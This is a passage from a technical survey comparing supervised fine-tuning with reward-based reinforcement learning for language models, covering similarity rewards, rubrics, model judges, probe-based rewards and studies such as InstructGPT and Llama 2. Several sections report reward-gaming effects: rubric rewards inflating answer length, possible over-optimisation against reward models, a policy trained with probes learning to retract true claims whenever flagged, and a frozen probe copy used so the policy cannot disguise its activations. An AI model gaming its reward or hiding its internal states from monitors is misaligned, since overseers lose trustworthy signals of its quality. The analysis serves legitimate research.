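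The gap also appears outside summarisation. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that training on the model's own samples strongly outperformed offline training on mathematics and open-ended instructions. DPO and GRPO performed similarly when both used such samples, which suggests that the choice of algorithm mattered less than the data. But these results don't settle why the samples help. In mathematics, for instance, a program can correctly judge each new answer, so judging them adds information that a fixed dataset lacks.

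### New judgements, new scores and a narrower search

A learned reward may improve a policy by supplying new human judgements, by scoring responses that nobody has labelled, or by narrowing the search to policies that are best by some simple standard. The information paradox concerns only the last two, because new judgements add information.

In the Pythia experiments, the human comparisons appear to have mattered most. The smaller model's win rate rose by 23.5 points when DPO introduced them, and using a reward model on the same comparisons added another 6.4. For the larger model, the gains were 24.4 and 5.9 points. So about four fifths of the improvement over SFT came without a separate scorer. This split is rough because no model received the same amount of extra training through SFT, for example on the summaries that raters preferred.

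The value of new scores is harder to separate from that of a narrower search, because the two-stage method provides both. Best-of-n gives some evidence about the scores alone, since it uses them without training the policy further. Swamy and colleagues found that it improved a DPO model's summaries even when the scores came from the model's own probabilities, and that scores from a separate reward model improved them more. Scores for new responses are therefore useful even without a further search for a better policy.

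None of these experiments tests SFT against reinforcement learning on the same information, because the SFT models had only demonstrations, while both later methods also had comparisons. Swamy and colleagues suggest that their argument carries over to demonstrations, but they support this by analogy and by citing other studies. The equivalent method for demonstrations would be to learn a scorer from them by inverse reinforcement learning and then train the policy on its scores.

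Such a scorer could repeat SFT's mistake if it were trained on a single prompt. It might learn only to tell letter A from the model's own letters to Ruth, and so give low scores to both the good paraphrase (B) and the fabrication (D). Training on thousands of prompts might work better, because warm, plain letters like B would appear among both the references and the model's samples, while invented memories would appear only among the samples. A scorer that learned this difference could rate B above D, even though no rater had compared them.

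## Scores from reference answers, rubrics and model judges

Inverse reinforcement learning can turn reference answers into a scorer without any comparisons. Take the policy that is best under a KL penalty of strength 1, which writes response y with probability π(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)) / Z. Training adjusts the parameters of the reward r to make the references as likely as possible under that policy. With A as the only reference, the update to those parameters is

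∇r(A) − Σ π(y) ∇r(y),

where the sum runs over all responses. It raises the score of the reference and lowers the average score of what the policy currently writes.

How much this adds to SFT depends on the scorer. If each letter to Ruth has its own adjustable score, the first update changes the four scores by the same amounts that SFT on A changes the logits, so the scorer has the same error as SFT.

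Now suppose the scorer can only add a number w to the score of any letter that claims a memory the sender can't have. None of the references makes such a claim and 15% of the model's letters do, so the push on w is −0.15. When w reaches −2, the best policy writes D only 2.3% of the time and writes A and B 34% of the time each. B has become more likely even though the data contain only A. The dull letter, C, has also risen from 25% to 29%, because this scorer can't penalize dullness.

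A neural network falls between these two scorers. It can learn to detect invented memories, but it can also learn any other difference between the references and the model's own text. If the writers happened to prefer short sentences or sign off with the same phrase, the scorer could reward those habits as readily as honesty.

### Closeness to the reference

A cruder method skips the inference and assumes that a response is good if it means roughly what the reference means. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, tested this at the company Inflection AI. The policy writes eight responses to each prompt. An embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, processes each response y and the reference y*. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

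r(y) = E(y) · E(y*) / (|E(y)| |E(y*)|).

The cosine similarity between the two lists equals 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. Reinforcement learning then favours the responses closest to the reference. The idea came from OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service, which lets customers build a grader from text matching, similarity of meaning, another model's scores or labels, and program code.

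They compared RLSR with SFT on the same 100,000 examples from each of two instruction collections, Tülu and Infinity. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval, with the benchmark's adjustment for length. In AlpacaEval, a model judge compares responses to general requests against a fixed set of answers. The small embedding model has 33 million parameters and the large one has 8 billion.

| Policy and data | SFT | RLSR, small embedding model | RLSR, large embedding model | SFT, then RLSR with the large one |
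|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Tülu | 4.1% | 8.6% | 7.2% | 10.6% |
| Qwen 7B, Tülu | 8.3% | 16.4% | 14.2% | 17.5% |
| Qwen 32B, Tülu | 14.1% | 19.1% | 20.1% | 20.5% |
| Llama 8B, Infinity | 14.9% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 30.5% |
| Qwen 7B, Infinity | 21.0% | 26.3% | 30.4% | 31.9% |
| Qwen 32B, Infinity | 37.1% | 35.9% | 42.2% | 46.5% |

RLSR beat SFT in nine of the twelve comparisons, and running it after SFT beat SFT alone every time. It used no new human judgements, so the gains must come from the policy's own samples and from the information about meaning already in the embedding model. Some of the gains also depend on the adjustment for length, since RLSR's responses were often shorter. Without that adjustment, SFT led RLSR by 10.9% to 10.4% for Qwen 32B on Tülu.

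SFT did far better than RLSR on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. With the Tülu data, Llama scored 58.4% after SFT but only 20.6% and 13.7% after the two versions of RLSR, compared with 18.0% before any fine-tuning. A response that exceeds its word limit can mean almost the same as one that keeps to it, so the two can get nearly the same reward. The gaps were much smaller for the Qwen models, and SFT followed by RLSR did better than SFT alone for all three models. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because RLSR needs much more computation and the researchers ran SFT with different software and a single learning rate for every model.

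For Ruth's letters, rewarding similarity to A fixes one of SFT's faults but keeps another. Suppose the similarities to A are 1.0 for A itself, 0.9 for B, 0.8 for D and 0.6 for C. These figures are invented, but D might well score higher than C, because D mentions the father's roses and C could be about anybody. The average reward is then 0.84. The policy gradient raises B's logit by 0.018, where SFT would have lowered it. But it lowers C's by 0.060 and D's by only 0.006, so training discourages the dull letter much more than the false one.

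A good answer that takes a different approach from the reference fares worst. Letter E, the best the model can write, would score below D if it said nothing about the garden. More references per prompt would not necessarily help. Suppose half the writers mention the garden and the other half offer to take over some of Ruth's work, and that the embeddings of the two kinds of letter are 60 degrees apart. A letter of either kind has an average similarity of (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 to the references. A letter whose embedding lies halfway between them is 30 degrees from each and scores 0.87, so the reward would favour a vague compromise that no writer chose. The experiments didn't test such cases separately, but RLSR raised Qwen 32B's score for creative writing on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 2.4 after SFT to 6.9 with the Infinity data. The reward may penalise variety less than the geometry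 suggests, or its other benefits may outweigh the harm.

### Scores from a checklist

A rubric lists what a good response should and shouldn't do, so a response can meet it without resembling any reference. Each criterion carries points, some of them negative. A model judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the score is

(points for all the criteria met) / (sum of the positive points),

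with negative results counted as 0. Suppose a rubric for Ruth's card gives 5 points for mentioning something particular about her father, 3 for expressing sympathy and 2 for keeping to two sentences, and deducts 8 for claiming a memory the sender can't have. A and B score 1.0, C scores 0.5 and D scores 0.2. This is the right order, but it depends on somebody having foreseen the fabrication. Without the last criterion, D would score 1.0.

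Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-32B with such scores at Ant Group. They used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI published, each with a physician-written rubric of about 11 criteria. They trained on the 4,000 easier conversations and tested on the remaining 1,000, called HealthBench Hard. They also ran SFT on the ideal answers that HealthBench supplies for most conversations.

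| Training | Mode | Grader | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on ideal answers | Without thinking | Kimi K2 | 0.199 | 0.0004 |
| RL, with a fixed copy of the model as judge | Thinking | GPT-4.1 | 0.147 | 0.446 |
| RL, with the model in training as judge | Thinking | GPT-4.1 | 0.147 | 0.500 |

The scores of 0.446 for rubrics and 0.0004 for SFT are not directly comparable, because the model could reason before answering in only one of the tests and different models graded the responses. The choice of grader can change scores substantially. When the untrained model answered in thinking mode, it scored 0.288 with itself as grader, 0.250 with Kimi K2 and 0.147 with GPT-4.1. Since GPT-4.1 was the strictest of the three, switching graders would not eliminate the advantage of rubrics over SFT, but the size of that advantage is unknown.

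The SFT score is also suspiciously low, since imitating good medical answers should not leave a model with almost no points. The description of the run is hard to follow. Ye and colleagues report the score of the version with the lowest validation loss after 200 steps, but 4,000 examples in batches of 64 make about 63 steps per pass, so the three passes they describe would end before step 200. The validation loss had also been rising since the first pass. They suggest that SFT failed because its examples contained no reasoning, but a badly tuned run could also explain the score, so the result is weak evidence about SFT in general.

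The improvement from RL is easier to trust because the same grader scored the model before and after. More surprisingly, the model did better when it judged its own answers during training than when a separate judge did. RL had not harmed its ability to judge. Its agreement with physicians' verdicts, on a scale where 1 is perfect, went from 0.670 to 0.675, compared with 0.709 for GPT-4.1. Dropping the separate judge also halved the number of processors needed and shortened each training step by 25% to 35%.

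GPT-4.1 did the final grading, so the scores weren't just the model's assessment of its own answers. But GPT-4.1 used the same kind of rubric that the model had trained on, and could miss faults that the rubrics don't cover. Training also made the answers grow until they reached the maximum length, and made them less concise, clear and readable. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so a reward built from a checklist encourages length unless the checklist penalises it. A patient with one question may find an answer that covers everything harder to use than one that covers less.

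### Writing a better checklist

Physicians' rubrics are expensive, and Ye and colleagues gained less from rubrics in synthetic data than from rubrics written by experts. In work at Meta, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to improve automatically written rubrics, described in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. Their method, RRD, starts with a prompt and eight sample responses from strong models. A language model proposes criteria. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into finer ones, because it is too broad to separate the responses. For example, all four letters to Ruth meet the criterion "expresses sympathy", which might become "expresses sympathy in words that fit this loss".

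RRD then discards criteria that repeat others or favour a weak model's responses over a strong model's. It stops after 15 rejected proposals. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

More criteria help only if they measure different things. Suppose each of m criteria votes for one of two responses, leaning towards the better one by an average of μ, with noise of standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ between the noise in any two votes. Shen and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong verdict is at most

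exp(−(μ²/2σ²) × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)).

The last fraction is the effective number of independent criteria. Twenty criteria count as 20 if ρ is 0, but as only 3.0 if ρ is 0.3. At a ρ of 0.3, 7 criteria already count as 2.5, and adding more can't raise the total above 3.3. RRD therefore weights the criteria to avoid counting similar ones several times.

The next table shows how often GPT-4o, using different rubrics, picked the better of two responses. JudgeBench contains hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. PPE, the collection of real users' choices, is closer to open-ended work.

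| Rubric given to GPT-4o | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after seeing sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| RRD | 73.3% | 73.7% |

On JudgeBench, GPT-4o did worse with careless rubrics, written from the prompt alone, than with no rubric. It also did worse than guessing, which suggests that the criteria rewarded qualities that the wrong answers had more of.

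Much of RRD's gain on JudgeBench may have come from correct answers in the sample responses used to write the rubrics. GPT-4o wrote both responses in every JudgeBench pair, but half the samples came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model that may often have answered correctly. When GPT-4o wrote all the samples, accuracy with RRD was 62.3%, and the gain over using no rubric fell from 17.7 points to 6.7. The full method's 6.6-point gain on PPE is probably a better guide to how much it helps on open-ended tasks.

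Shen and colleagues also used the rubrics as rewards to train two small models on 4,000 prompts from real users. They tested the models on BiGGen Bench, which grades free-form responses against criteria specific to each prompt.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.9% | 67.0% |
| Judge's verdicts without a rubric | 78.5% | 66.3% |
| Rubrics written after seeing sample responses | 79.2% | 66.9% |
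| RRD | 82.8% | 71.1% |

The finer rubrics gave the best policy for both models, and the simpler rewards barely helped. The paper also reports that reward rose by up to 160% during training, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier rubrics, but this is weaker evidence because each method measured progress with its own rubric. The comparisons show which rubrics make better rewards, but none included SFT, so they don't show what rubrics add to training on demonstrations.

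The filter that treats the stronger model's responses as better could also be unreliable for some kinds of writing. Shen and colleagues warn that people may prefer more cautious or shorter responses than the stronger model gives, and they recommend switching the filter off in such areas. For example, if stronger models tend to write more elaborate letters of condolence, the filter could remove a criterion that favours plain ones.

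### Judges that reason first

A rubric fixes the criteria before the judge sees the response, while some judges choose criteria as they read. A generative reward model takes a prompt and two responses, writes out its reasoning and criticisms, and then picks the better response. The two approaches can be combined. According to Ye and colleagues, the Chinese company Moonshot had its Kimi K2 model, released in 2025, compare pairs of responses against a limited set of rubrics to produce a reward.

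Developers usually train such a judge by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human choice and 0 otherwise. Rewarding only the final answer works well for mathematics, where a model rarely reaches the right number by bad reasoning. But a judge that guesses between two options will be right half the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasons it gave for the correct guesses.

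Wang and colleagues at Alibaba found flawed reasons behind many of the leading models' correct verdicts, and behind 44% of the correct verdicts by a judge with 7 billion parameters. A judge that gave sound criticisms almost never reached the wrong verdict.

They therefore added human critiques to the reward. The judge receives −1 for an unusable format, 0 for a wrong verdict, and 1 for a right verdict, plus a bonus of up to 1 if the verdict is right and its main criticisms match the human's. A second model extracts the main points from both critiques and calculates the F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's points that the human also made with the share of the human's points that the judge found. If a judge makes three points about D, the human made two, and they have one in common, those shares are 1/3 and 1/2, which gives an F1 score of 0.4. The bonus requires more than 0.5,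 so this judge wouldn't receive it. Using only the share of the human's points that the judge found would encourage the judge to list every fault it can think of.

Asking a model whether a critique was sound worked less well than having it compare the critique with a human's. On 49 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when asked directly and 86% of the time when it compared the main points with a human critique. Two judges, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, became more accurate on new comparisons when trained with the bonus than when trained on verdicts alone.

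Because few datasets include human critiques, the team also trained a separate network to predict the combined reward from the prompt, the two responses and the judge's critique. They kept updating it as the judge changed, since its predictions would otherwise become less reliable. They report results close to those from using human critiques throughout, with much less annotation.

RLSR's weakness also appears here, in a milder form. A judge that finds a real fault in a letter gets no bonus if the annotator mentioned a different one. The problem is smaller because people reading the same bad letter are more likely to agree on its main fault than people writing good letters are to choose the same words. A correct verdict also still gets a point without the bonus.

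### Reading the score from inside the model

All these judges give their assessments as text or a final score. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) instead takes its assessments from a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. It uses probes, which are small networks that learn to predict from these activations some property of the text, such as whether a claim in it is false.

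The researchers set out to reduce false claims in long answers by Google's Gemma 3 12B. For labels, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract about 5 million claims from Gemma's answers and check them with web searches. Gemini found 23% of the claims unsupported. One probe learned to locate claims and another to predict which were unsupported. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes, trained on Gemini's grades, estimate the chance that the retraction or correction succeeded, and that estimate is the main part of the reward. Gemma itself checks that the text is readable and specific.

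The probes are smaller than a full reward model and build on features that the language model has already learned, so they can fit the data in fewer ways. They are also cheaper. Prasad and colleagues estimate that 300 steps of training would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini as the judge, compared with about $3,800 with the probes. The team ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model to stop the policy from learning to disguise its activations.

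The probes also extracted more information from the model than it could express in words. When the probes were used to choose among 256 attempts by the untrained model, the chosen attempt successfully corrected or retracted about 34% of the errors the system had flagged, compared with about 22% when the model graded its own attempts in writing. In an earlier version of the project, training on the model's own grades made it fabricate more.

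The full system reduced false claims by 58%, but the trained policy accounted for only 10 points of that when it wrote without help. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer during writing, which seems to have made the model more careful in the rest of the text. The corrections themselves accounted for the other 13 points. When the researchers recorded corrections separately instead of inserting them, the total reduction was 31%.

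They also tried SFT on the data used to train the reward probes. Judging by the number of training steps, they apparently used only the roughly 176,500 corrections and retractions that Gemini had graded as successful. If so, selecting those examples had already put a good deal of information about quality into the SFT data.

| Training | Reduction with corrections inserted | Reduction with corrections kept separate | Reduction from the policy alone |
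|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on successful corrections and retractions | 39.4% | 9.6% | about 0% |
| RL with probes | 58% | 31% | 10% |

The first RL figure uses the best of 32 attempts at each correction, but the paper's detailed results give about 57% with a single attempt, so extra sampling doesn't explain the gap. Two other differences might explain it. Prasad and colleagues evaluated the SFT model with one random seed and RL with three, and the RL runs trained on nearly 12 million attempts, more than 60 times as many as SFT had. The larger number is partly a benefit of the method, since scores that are easy to produce make it practical to train on so many attempts. But the experiment doesn't show how SFT would have done with 12 million graded examples.

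Corrections are also easier to judge than condolence letters. A correction can be worded in many ways, but a web search can usually show whether it is true. A probe might detect that the model is making up the afternoon among the roses in D and still fail to detect whether a letter is warm enough.

The reward gave the model nothing for keeping a claim, even a true one, so the model learned to back down nearly every time the probe challenged it. Before training, the model kept between 29% and 43% of the true claims that the probe wrongly flagged. After training, it kept almost none. The total number of errors still fell, because these false alarms came up only about once per answer.

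## Experiments on what a reward adds beyond demonstrations

Models trained with a reward usually beat models trained on demonstrations alone, but they have usually had other advantages too, such as thousands of new human judgements, help from a stronger model or far more computation. A win rate alone is therefore weak evidence of how much the reward contributed.

### Summaries better than their references

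Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to choose between a model's summary of a Reddit post and the summary the post's author had written. Labellers chose the model's summary 61% of the time for a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback, and 43% of the time for an SFT model ten times larger. A perfect imitator of Reddit users would score about 50%, so the SFT model came fairly close to matching the human writers, while the much smaller feedback model did better than they did.

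Length accounts for some of the feedback models' advantage. Summaries had to stay under 48 tokens, and within that limit the feedback models wrote longer ones, which labellers tended to prefer. The researchers estimated this effect by fitting a formula that predicted each choice from who wrote the two summaries and the ratio of their lengths, then setting the lengths equal. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback and SFT models. With length corrected for, the feedback model of that size still beat the reference summaries about 65% of the time. Labellers gave full marks for overall quality to 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% of the SFT model's. Its largest improvement was in covering the important information in the post.

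The researchers then had the models summarise news articles, and labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The models in the table all have 6.7 billion parameters.

| Source of the news summaries | Average length (characters) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, prompted with examples | 142 | 4.60 |
| SFT on Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
| Human feedback on Reddit summaries | 175 | 5.25 |
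| SFT on news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

SFT on Reddit posts left the model slightly worse at summarizing news than the pretrained model, while training with human feedback on Reddit posts brought it close to a model fine-tuned on news. The feedback model's summaries were 48 characters longer than the Reddit SFT model's. Based on the researchers' estimates of how much extra length raised each model's score, this difference accounts for 0.2 to 0.4 points of the 0.84-point gap between the two. The news reference summaries were also a weak standard. They came from highlights on the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline, and labellers rated the article's first three sentences well above them.

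Feedback clearly helped, but the feedback model also had more information than the SFT model. It had all the demonstrations plus almost 65,000 comparisons from the same pool of labellers who judged the finished models, so it had learned its judges' preferences. The SFT model had learned only from demonstrations by Reddit users, who weren't writing for these judges.

### InstructGPT against its own SFT model

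The best-known result about InstructGPT is that labellers preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward, because GPT-3 had not been fine-tuned on instructions. A more informative comparison is with a 175-billion-parameter model that Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned on their labellers' demonstrations. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's response 73.4% of the time, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points.

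InstructGPT again had more information than the SFT baseline. Both models learned from demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts, but InstructGPT also learned from rankings on about 33,000. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of these, or 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, for a total of between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairwise judgements. But the SFT baseline also benefited from the reward model, because OpenAI used the reward model to select it.

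Labellers who had supplied none of the training data ranked the models in much the same way as those who had. The researchers also divided the training labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. InstructGPT had therefore learned something more general than the tastes of particular people, although all the labellers came from the same hiring services.

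The choice of demonstrations mattered about as much as the reward. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0. Labellers preferred these models to the SFT baseline only 29.8% and 26.8% of the time, which is odds of 2.4 to 1 and 2.7 to 1 in the baseline's favour. They favoured InstructGPT over the baseline by 2.8 to 1. The baseline was trained on only 13,000 demonstrations, but these were a better match for what OpenAI's customers asked for. The public collections lean towards tasks that are easy to grade automatically, such as classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

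### Llama 2's reward scores

Meta's developers describe a similar experience with demonstrations in *Llama 2* (2023). They set aside millions of examples from other sources, had annotators write better ones, and stopped at 27,540. They compared 180 of the annotators' answers with the SFT model's and were surprised that the model's were often competitive. They then put more effort into collecting preference comparisons, eventually gathering over 1.4 million.

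A reward model gave the SFT version of Llama 2 scores close to those of later versions, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A sceptic could conclude that most of the improvement came from SFT. Some of the remaining gain might also come from training the model on its own text, which would reduce exposure bias, rather than from learning what people prefer.

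The plot is weak evidence for this, because a reward model's scores aren't comparable across prompts. Suppose scores vary across prompts in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, and the later model scores 1 point higher than the SFT model on every prompt. The two distributions would overlap by about 87% and look nearly the same. Yet a 1-point lead on the same prompt predicts that raters will choose the later model 73% of the time, about as often as they chose InstructGPT. But the plot may also exaggerate the benefit of RLHF, because the later versions were trained to raise scores of this kind, and over-optimisation could have widened the gap without improving the answers.

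Unlike the sceptic, Meta's developers claimed that the superior writing abilities of language models are "fundamentally driven by RLHF", as quoted in Interconnects' newsletter article *Llama 2*. They didn't test this against further SFT at the same cost, and they reported a case in which the reward-based stages damaged writing. The third RLHF version, which they had fine-tuned only on the highest-scoring samples from the second, was worse than earlier versions at composing rhyming lines in poems. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions addressed the problem.

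### A smaller judge against a larger writer

More recent experiments replace human labellers with other models, so they can test whether a stronger model helps more by writing answers or by judging them. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) used a larger model to help with SFT than with reinforcement learning. They started with Command R7B, a small Cohere model that had already been through SFT. They trained one copy to imitate answers written by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and another by reinforcement learning, with GPT-OSS-20B, a model one-sixth the size, as the judge.

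The judge worked from checklists. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, had written one for each of about 56,000 prompts, usually with five to eight yes-or-no questions. The reward was the share of questions the judge answered with yes. If a prompt asked for three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", a response that used the word but met the other two requirements would score 2/3.

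| Training | IFEval | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 87.6% | 35.7% |
| SFT on answers by the 120B model | 81.9% | 83.6% | 31.8% |
| RL with the 20B judge | 84.2% | 89.6% | 39.3% |

RL scored 2.3 points higher than SFT on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check. RL also raised both mathematics scores, even though its prompts contained no mathematics, while SFT lowered them. Dash and colleagues attribute the drop to SFT training the model to match another model's text, which can overwrite abilities it already had. RL reinforces the model's own better answers and leaves more of its existing abilities intact. They used no KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain why those abilities survived.

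However, RL's lead on IFEval depended on DeepSeek-R1's checklists as well as on the judge. After 200 steps with the same judge, RL had reached only 75.1% using checklists written by the starting model, compared with 82.4% using DeepSeek's. When the judge gave a single verdict on the whole response, without a checklist, RL finished at 80.8%, just below SFT. With DeepSeek's checklists but the starting model as judge, RL brought no improvement. So the reward helped when strong models supplied both the criteria and the verdicts, but SFT had no access to the criteria. A closer comparison would use the same checklists to select the best of the 120B model's answers, then fine-tune on those.

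RL also used many more judgements than SFT used demonstrations. Five hundred training steps with 256 responses each produce 128,000 responses, and at five to eight questions per response, the judge would have given between 640,000 and a million verdicts. The test also differs from judging open-ended writing because it checks features such as length, format and keywords, and the experiment covered only one model of one size. It does show that a policy can learn to satisfy the checking program from the verdicts of an imperfect model judge that has no access to that program.

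Unlike RLSR's reward, which did badly on IFEval, Dash and colleagues' reward asked directly about the constraints that IFEval tests.

### When demonstrations leave little to add

Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the contribution of the RL stage separately and found almost none. Each task describes a failed AI training run, with its settings and excerpts from its logs. The model being tested has to identify the fault, calculate certain quantities and correct the settings, in a fixed format. A program grades each part and awards partial credit, so the reward is verifiable, not learned.

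They first compared SFT with RL from the same starting point, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. SFT on 1,200 correct answers nearly solved the tasks, while a short run of RL did nothing. So they asked instead what RL adds after SFT, and fixed the new tests and the wording of possible conclusions before the main run. The table shows the average score out of 1. The shifted tasks use forms and variants the model hadn't seen in training.

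| Training | Hard tasks | Shifted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| RL only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then RL | 0.830 | 0.858 |

The researchers expected RL to help on two kinds of task, hard ones and shifted ones. On the hard set, RL added 0.22 points out of 100 to the SFT model's score, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.51, so the true effect could be zero. On the shifted set, it added 0.33 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.68. SFT had gained about 52 points on each set.

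Sagtani and Garg suggest this is because GRPO, the RL algorithm they used, learns nothing from a group of answers that all have the same score. They sampled three answers to each task from the SFT model. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that it hadn't fully solved, all three answers received the same score, usually because the model kept making the same mistake. If their hypothesis is right, RL should add more when a model gets a task right on some attempts and wrong on others.

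The run was very small. It used 960 prompts (60 steps of 16), less than one pass through the 1,200 training tasks, and the whole study cost $8.69 in computation. The study used one model, one random seed and a low learning rate. The demonstrations were perfect because the program that generated the tasks also generated the answers.

Another reason the result carries over poorly to condolence letters is that the task was close to the best case for imitation. The answers consist of fault codes and numbers in a fixed format, so there are no good paraphrases for SFT to penalise, and the reference defines quality almost completely. In open-ended writing, the references are imperfect and a model's samples vary in quality, so scores can teach the model more. But Sagtani and Garg's advice to developers applies to both kinds of task, because comparing the finished model with the untrained one credits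 the reward with gains that came from the demonstrations. In their experiment, the demonstrations accounted for 51.5 of the 51.8 points gained on the shifted tasks.

### Memorising and generalising

The small gain under shift bears on a wider dispute over whether SFT teaches rules or only examples. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then changed the rules. In the first, a card game, the player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, finding a route through city streets, the model trained with compass directions such as "north" and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Each prompt stated the rules that applied.

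The researchers first trained every model with some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL. A program supplied the reward. The table shows performance under the new rules, measured as the share of games solved or the share of correct steps along the route.

| Task | Starting model | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
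| Route, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Route, shown as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

RL improved every score, while SFT lowered them all, in one case from 80.8% to 1.3%. In that case, the model probably kept answering with compass directions whatever the prompt asked for, since the drop is too steep to be explained by worse navigation alone. RL's gains in the card game were modest, since the model still failed about 85% of the time.

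*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes SFT's poor generalization to fixed training prompts. If every prompt contains the same instructions, "count a king as 10" fits the data as well as "count a king as the prompt tells you to", so the model doesn't have to learn to use the instructions. When the researchers varied the instructions during training, SFT generalized well to new ones. Adding worked reasoning to the demonstrations helped on harder versions of the tasks, such as larger puzzles and five cards instead of four. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on the paper's benchmarks.

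This shows that developers can avoid the failure, but it doesn't fully explain why RL avoided it. Chu and colleagues' RL runs also used a single set of rules, so a model could earn the same reward whether or not it read them. Dash and colleagues' explanation for their mathematics results may also apply here. RL strengthens answers the model already gives, so it may have disturbed less of the model's existing ability to follow a changed instruction.

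Later research has mostly shifted from which method generalises to which data SFT needs. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL generalises better in models that handle images and text, and proposes filtering the SFT data to close the gap. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which a question can have several correct answers and the reward is their total probability. Both methods learn the questions covered by the training data, and RL also generalises to every shifted mixture of questions in the analysis. This kind of reward gives full credit for any correct answer, including those absent from the demonstrations.

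*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds conflicting evidence on how to combine SFT and RL. In some studies, SFT made later RL less effective, or RL alone beat several mixtures of the two. Others reported that new methods outperformed SFT followed by RL, but some of those gains came from bugs in the training software. After the bugs were fixed, SFT followed by RL did best. The survey also reports that versions saved early in SFT can be better starting points for RL, so the SFT model with the highest score isn't always the best one to continue from.

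Nearly all these experiments use tasks with checkable answers. Kirk and colleagues instead used GPT-4 to judge how well models generalised on open-ended tasks. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles, as Stiennon and colleagues had. They also tested general instruction-following models trained by other researchers, using prompts from other collections and new prompts that each required several steps in sequence.

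RLHF beat SFT on every test set, whether familiar or not. Because a model that starts ahead can stay ahead without generalising any better, Kirk and colleagues also measured how far each model's win rate fell on unfamiliar prompts. The falls were similar for both methods on news and on the first set of unfamiliar instructions, although RLHF's lead in direct comparisons on those instructions grew by about 3.5 points. The multi-step instructions were the only set on which RLHF's win rate fell much less than SFT's. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may matter for chatbots, whose users ask for things far from the training data.

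Best-of-16 lost as much quality on news as the SFT model that supplied its samples. The reward model was still accurate there, agreeing with people on 71.6% of news comparisons and 75.8% of Reddit ones. The loss therefore probably came from the SFT model producing weaker samples on news, which choosing the best of 16 couldn't make up for.

In the instruction experiments, the SFT model's demonstrations came from DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The SFT model was therefore imitating a model that had already learned from a reward, so the experiments do not cleanly separate the two methods.

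### What the same labelling budget would buy

A developer with a fixed budget needs to know whether an hour of labelling helps more when people write answers or compare them. None of the experiments above shows which is better for open-ended tasks. Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford the demonstrations for a fair test. InstructGPT's rankings and Llama 2's comparisons supplemented demonstrations rather than replacing them.

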